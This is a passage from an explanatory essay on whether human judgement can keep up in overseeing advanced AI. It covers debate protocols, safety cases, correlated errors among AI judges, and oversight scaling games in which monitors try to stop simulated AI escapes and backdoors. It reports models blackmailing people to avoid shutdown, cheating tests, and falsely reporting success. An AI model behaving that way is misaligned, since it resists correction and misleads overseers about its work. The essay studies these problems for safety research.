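The shortage would develop slowly. If the rate fell to 0.36 immediately and 5% of seniors retired each year, about three quarters of the original number would remain after ten years and 60% after twenty. In Catrinescu's fuller simulation, which also includes layoffs, the firm has too few seniors from 2032. By 2035 it leaves only 1.5% of its work undone and spends 21% less on wages, so a manager would see little reason to worry. But by 2050 the share of work left undone reaches 9%.

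These dates depend on rates that nobody has measured, including how fast AI takes over work that needs judgement. If that rate is close to zero, the model predicts a lasting fall in demand for juniors but no shift away from seniors. The model correctly predicts a decline in junior jobs by mid-2026, but it also predicts that firms will need 17% to 31% fewer seniors by then, while payroll data show experienced workers' employment steady or rising. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to firms keeping staff they don't strictly need.

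For oversight, the most doubtful assumption is that people learn nothing from working with AI. A junior who uses AI and has to deal with the consequences when it fails may learn where it tends to go wrong, which an overseer needs to know and unaided practice doesn't teach. Catrinescu accepts this objection and leaves open whether such experience can replace practice without AI. It might not, because most of the 20 professionals who built models with an AI agent never noticed the main flaw in their work, so they could not learn from it.

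### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The best-tested remedy for learners is to change what the AI gives them. Catrinescu describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school students. Unrestricted access to an AI raised some students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but they later scored 17% lower than a control group in an exam without it. Other students used a version of the same model that withheld solutions and prompted them to work through the problem. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and they did as well as the control group in the exam. These were school exercises with known answers, and we don't know whether the same approach would work for training people to judge research or large software systems.

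Catrinescu proposes giving juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't do and having them do it without AI's help. In the simulation, this raises the number of new seniors in 2035 from 36% to 59% of the 2022 level, but lowers the firm's annual output by about 4% because juniors do the work less well. No firm has trialled this.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. The records would at least show whether a skill was declining. Nobody has yet tested whether practising without AI preserves skills, and the rule against using it may be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after stricter warnings, so the researchers had to move to another platform where they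 could record participants' screens.

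## Can human judgement support the oversight of systems beyond us?

Practising without AI could at best keep people as good at judging as they are now, while the systems they oversee go on improving. Researchers who work on scalable oversight hope that this will be enough, because people would judge only small pieces of a problem and AIs would do the rest. Their methods make three assumptions about the people:

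- **Hard questions break into parts that people can judge.** Someone who can't tell whether a research programme has made an AI safe may still be able to tell whether one experiment had a proper control group.
- **People's errors on those parts are not systematic.** Random slips cancel out over many verdicts, but mistakes that everyone makes do not.
- **Developers can afford enough verdicts.** A method that needed a million expert opinions for every answer would be useless.

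### How many verdicts does debate need?

The assumption about cost has the most encouraging mathematics behind it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate a judge has to read. They treat a computation as a network of simple logic steps, each of which turns two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Alice writes down the result of every step. If her final answer is wrong, Bob points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. With s steps, it takes log₂(s) bits to say where the error is and three more to check it:

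bits the judge reads = log₂(s) + 3

The judge needs about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion, so a million times more work for the AIs adds only 20 bits. For every problem in PSPACE, the class that debate can settle in principle, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the size of the question.

This result assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and always knows which step is wrong, but a debater facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know which step is wrong. The judge also only has to make very easy checks, such as confirming that "1 and 0" gives 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the amount of work required changes when debaters have limited computing power or when the judge must give an opinion about human values.

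Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, study debaters with limited computing power. In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that two thirds of the papers in a field are correct and support it, where a majority would be enough. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a sixth of all the papers don't belong on her list. Bob can pick a paper from her list at random, and his chance of picking a false one is at least

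(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99 papers, one false claim would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual pieces of evidence. She must then use arguments that would survive a few mistakes.

The claim Bob picks may itself be complicated, so Alice splits it up in turn, until a person can judge what is left. With a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a false claim in any one debate. A 95% chance of catching Alice would take about 3,070 debates, each ending in one human verdict. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of the tree if every claim splits into 99, but at ten minutes per verdict it is still about three months of full-time work for one person. Li and colleagues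 prove that no method can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask.

The calculation also assumes that every human verdict is correct. Suppose people wrongly reject 1% of sound claims. Over 3,070 debates, they would reject about 31 sound claims and only about three false ones. Having three people judge each claim and taking the majority verdict would cut the wrongful rejections to about one if their errors were independent, but would leave them at about 31 if they all made the same mistakes.

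### Errors that don't average out

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI has sketched one for an AI trained by debate. The AI would do research for its developer in an offline data centre, where it might run for 12 hours and send back a paper before the developer reset everything. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play almost as well as they can.
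2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. So few errors could not cause a disaster in this setting.

The claim about wrong answers depends on human judges. Training needs more verdicts than people could give, so a model simulates the judges. The developer must show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the simulation doesn't add many of its own. Random errors should average out during training.

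UK AISI suggests testing people in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, though their accuracy may not carry over to other subjects. Where there are no known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but could miss others. Nobody yet knows how much systematic error would be acceptable. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and concludes that the overall argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

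The sketch is also limited to low-stakes settings. Since nobody can say which errors people would miss, it assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. The AI is still safe if a disaster would take many bad actions and the AI can't get that many past the checks. The argument fails for a system that could do irreversible damage with a single action.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. The rules of a debate between two AIs, Alice and Bob, could let Bob overrule the human verdict on any 1% of questions, so that Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever verdicts he changes. This works if both sides have unlimited computing power.

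It is hard to decide what the 1% is a percentage of. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge. If 30% of debates ended on questions that people always get wrong, the judges would be wrong at least 30% of the time, even if their judgement were no worse than before. In the discussion below the post, a commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions without known answers. One reply was to give a sample of them to larger teams with more expertise and time. That would reveal the mistakes people make when they are rushed or ill-informed, but not the mistakes that the larger teams make too.

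Irving, who helped to invent debate, gives an example of a mistake that experts might share: "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, where this bias could affect a large share of verdicts.

### Four judgements and one shared mistake

Suppose a developer bases the conclusion that a new model is safe on four judgements, and the conclusion fails only if all four are wrong. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the risk is

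0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the errors always coincide, the risk is 1 in 10, and the last three judgements have added nothing.

Even a slight dependence between judgements can greatly increase the risk that they are all wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all four judgements rest on the same false assumption, and that their other errors are independent. Each judgement is still wrong 10% of the time, and the correlation between any two of them is only 0.09. But the risk that all four are wrong is now about 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than if they were fully independent. Adding more judgements based on the same assumption could never bring that risk below 1%. The developer would also struggle to discover the problem from experience, because it would need about 300 past cases with known outcomes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

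This is a central worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which researchers at AISI published in May 2026. The paper examines a plan in which AIs do more and more of the research into whether the next, more capable AI is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper argues that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the AIs doing the research do not sabotage it.

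The argument distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear tests of success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, people are systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Safety researchers may not get such a correction in time. They can't give a dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how informative those are.

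The paper predicts that people will find it harder to spot errors in AI research than in human research. The experiments on judge hacking suggest that training an AI on reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have more work to read, and they may not be able to understand some of the arguments.

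Even if every piece of research is sound within its stated uncertainty, people can combine the pieces wrongly. Ten papers might each give some evidence that the next AI is safe while all relying on the same theory of how such systems behave. The AIs that write the papers also share training data, the reviewers share biases, and the papers share methods. Debate usually combines claims by simple logic, such as accepting a conclusion if all its supporting claims are true. It has no established way to combine ten probabilities that depend on one another.

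This is a strong argument against treating a large body of approved research as proof of safety. It gives weaker support to the prediction that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research, because nobody has measured that. The paper's examples come from models released earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that bad work is common, but the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

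### Can AI help keep pace?

On the most optimistic view, help for overseers will improve as fast as the systems they oversee. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they have good reason to trust. People could still understand its work, because it would be in their own field and at about their own level. That AI would then help align its successor.

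Leike points to recent progress as evidence that this is feasible. Anthropic's tests had found models willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After some fairly simple additions to the training data, this kind of behaviour fell almost to zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith also gives a commercial reason to expect better methods of checking, which is that companies can't automate much other valuable work until someone can evaluate it. But he warns that these methods may come too late, or may suit fields where mistakes matter less.

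Leike also reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of that year. The essay suggests compensating for poor research judgement by letting AIs try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results several times. A reader objected that research involves vague judgements throughout, including how to structure code and which patterns to report, so nobody can isolate and check them. Repeating a result also helps little if the same model makes the same doubtful choice each time.

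Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure whether oversight keeps pace. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. Each model received a rating for each role, calculated as in chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G and H are the two ratings. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. The researchers then estimated how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

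They used these estimates to study a chain of oversight like the one Leike describes, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The table shows the chance that every check succeeds when the final model is 400 points above the first in general ability and the number of checks is chosen to maximise that chance.

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success |
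|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in debate, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks beside the others. It is more encouraging that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the auditors, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker attackers.

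No people acted as overseers in these games, so the percentages don't estimate how well people would do. The researchers also told the models to misbehave, and a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and in Wargames another AI decided whether the escape had succeeded. The calculation for the chain assumes that the links are independent and that the trends continue in a straight line. The study is better evidence that the outcome depends on the task, particularly on whether extra ability helps overseers more than it helps the systems trying to evade them.

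Engels and colleagues also point out that developers would have to succeed with each new generation of AI. If overseeing each generation carried a 5% chance of permanent failure, the developers' chance of still being in control would fall below one half after 14 generations.

Recchia and colleagues also warn that people's own knowledge will help less as models learn more. Debate between AIs can make up for this only if one AI can expose the other's errors. Irving expects this to work when the two debaters are similar and one can see the other's reasoning or information. If one debater is much stronger, it may be able to make arguments that the other can't answer. Debate therefore needs critics that closely resemble the system they criticise, even though similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

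### Should AIs do most of the judging?

Developers could also leave most verdicts to AI judges, while people write the standards and check a sample. Anthropic already worked partly this way in January 2026. Leike describes one AI putting a model into staged situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judging what the model did. Claude also did most of the transcript reading. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

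The case for letting AI do most of the judging is strong where there is too much for people to read, or where people are less accurate than the AI. Nobody could employ enough reviewers to read every action of every AI agent. If people judged only a small sample, several specialists could spend a week on each case, instead of one tired reviewer spending two minutes.

The main objection is again that AIs share mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate is

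pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5%. At the highest correlation possible for these rates, about 0.69, both accept 5%, because the weaker judge catches none of the stronger judge's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models, drawn from a set of 15, judge the same claims. The correlation between errors in the models' text answers averaged 0.25. Choosing judges from different model families helped little. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett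 and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading AI judges gave only about as much independent information as two.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that better models make more similar mistakes. Using a different type of AI judge, such as a decision model, may not solve this problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors, though some of these may reflect disagreement among the human raters rather than real errors.

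A human audit can be more useful than another AI opinion, even if the person is less accurate, because the person may make different errors. Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that auditors should give their verdict before they see the AI's, so that their errors stay different.

Overseers also need to know where to look for errors that two judges share, because the judges won't disagree about them. Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that needs no answer key. They give both judges a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst results, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could establish that at least 11% were. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those look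 like confident agreement.

The researchers also trained a detector that took the claims both models accepted and ranked them by how likely they were to be false. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. The detector could save auditors time on routine work, but would help them much less with the unfamiliar research that most needs an audit.

### Choosing work that machines can check

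The remaining position is that developers should change the work so that less of it depends on anyone's opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AIs propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks already measure these failures, so the AIs could try many ideas without a person judging each one. The strongest methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' other abilities.

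Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026 by researchers from AISI and the research group Timaeus, wants to rely more on mathematics. It hopes to prove that certain training methods would lead to safe behaviour under stated assumptions. It believes "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research to pursue. The case for this position has become stronger as AIs have learned to write long proofs that a computer can check.

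But people still have to judge whether the theorem or benchmark captures what they care about. A program can count how often a model lies in a test, but that count doesn't show whether the model would lie when much more was at stake. Resolution accepts that its theorems will describe simplified versions of real systems, so experiments will still have to test them. It is also not confident that automated research will succeed in time.

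Verification also has mathematical limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) that verifying even simple properties of a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that in the worst case, the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The result makes a general method for certifying any AI unlikely, but it doesn't rule out useful proofs about systems designed to be easy to verify.

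### Where the positions differ

The four positions overlap. Irving co-wrote both the result on how little a judge must read and the paper on why automated alignment is hard, and now helps lead Resolution. Supporters of all four positions could agree that people can't read everything and that machine-checked results are valuable where they exist. They disagree about facts that researchers could largely measure.

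The value of AI assistance depends on how accurate people remain as the system they are judging and their AI assistant both improve. The case for relying on assistance would be much stronger if people's accuracy held up over several generations of models trained to win approval, and much weaker if it fell steadily on tasks with known answers.

The argument about vague research judgements depends on whether the parts of a research question are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests testing this on finished projects whose results are too recent for the AI to have learned. The paper's concern would be weaker if people could judge the parts of such a project and combine those judgements into well-calibrated conclusions. If experts disagreed about the parts as much as about the whole, splitting up the question would help little.

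Whether AIs should do most of the judging depends on how often AI judges and human auditors miss the same fault. A very low rate, on natural faults as well as planted ones, would justify letting AIs give most verdicts. A few serious faults that both missed would count heavily against doing so, because more judges of the same kind would not catch them.

The case for machine-checkable work depends on how well a good test result predicts a model's behaviour in situations the test's designers did not foresee. If models that passed did not behave noticeably better in those situations than models that failed, developers would have spent their effort on the wrong measurements.

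The deepest disagreement is about whether people will notice mistakes in time to correct them. Leike expects AI researchers to improve gradually, so that developers can adjust their safeguards with each new model. The AISI paper warns that a mistaken safety assessment may be discovered only after the developer has deployed a dangerous AI. Developers could get some evidence by comparing their past assessments with how each model later behaved. If serious problems had usually appeared early and in small ways, Leike's gradual approach would look safer. But such a record would cover only the failures that somebody noticed, in models less capable than the ones that cause the most concern.
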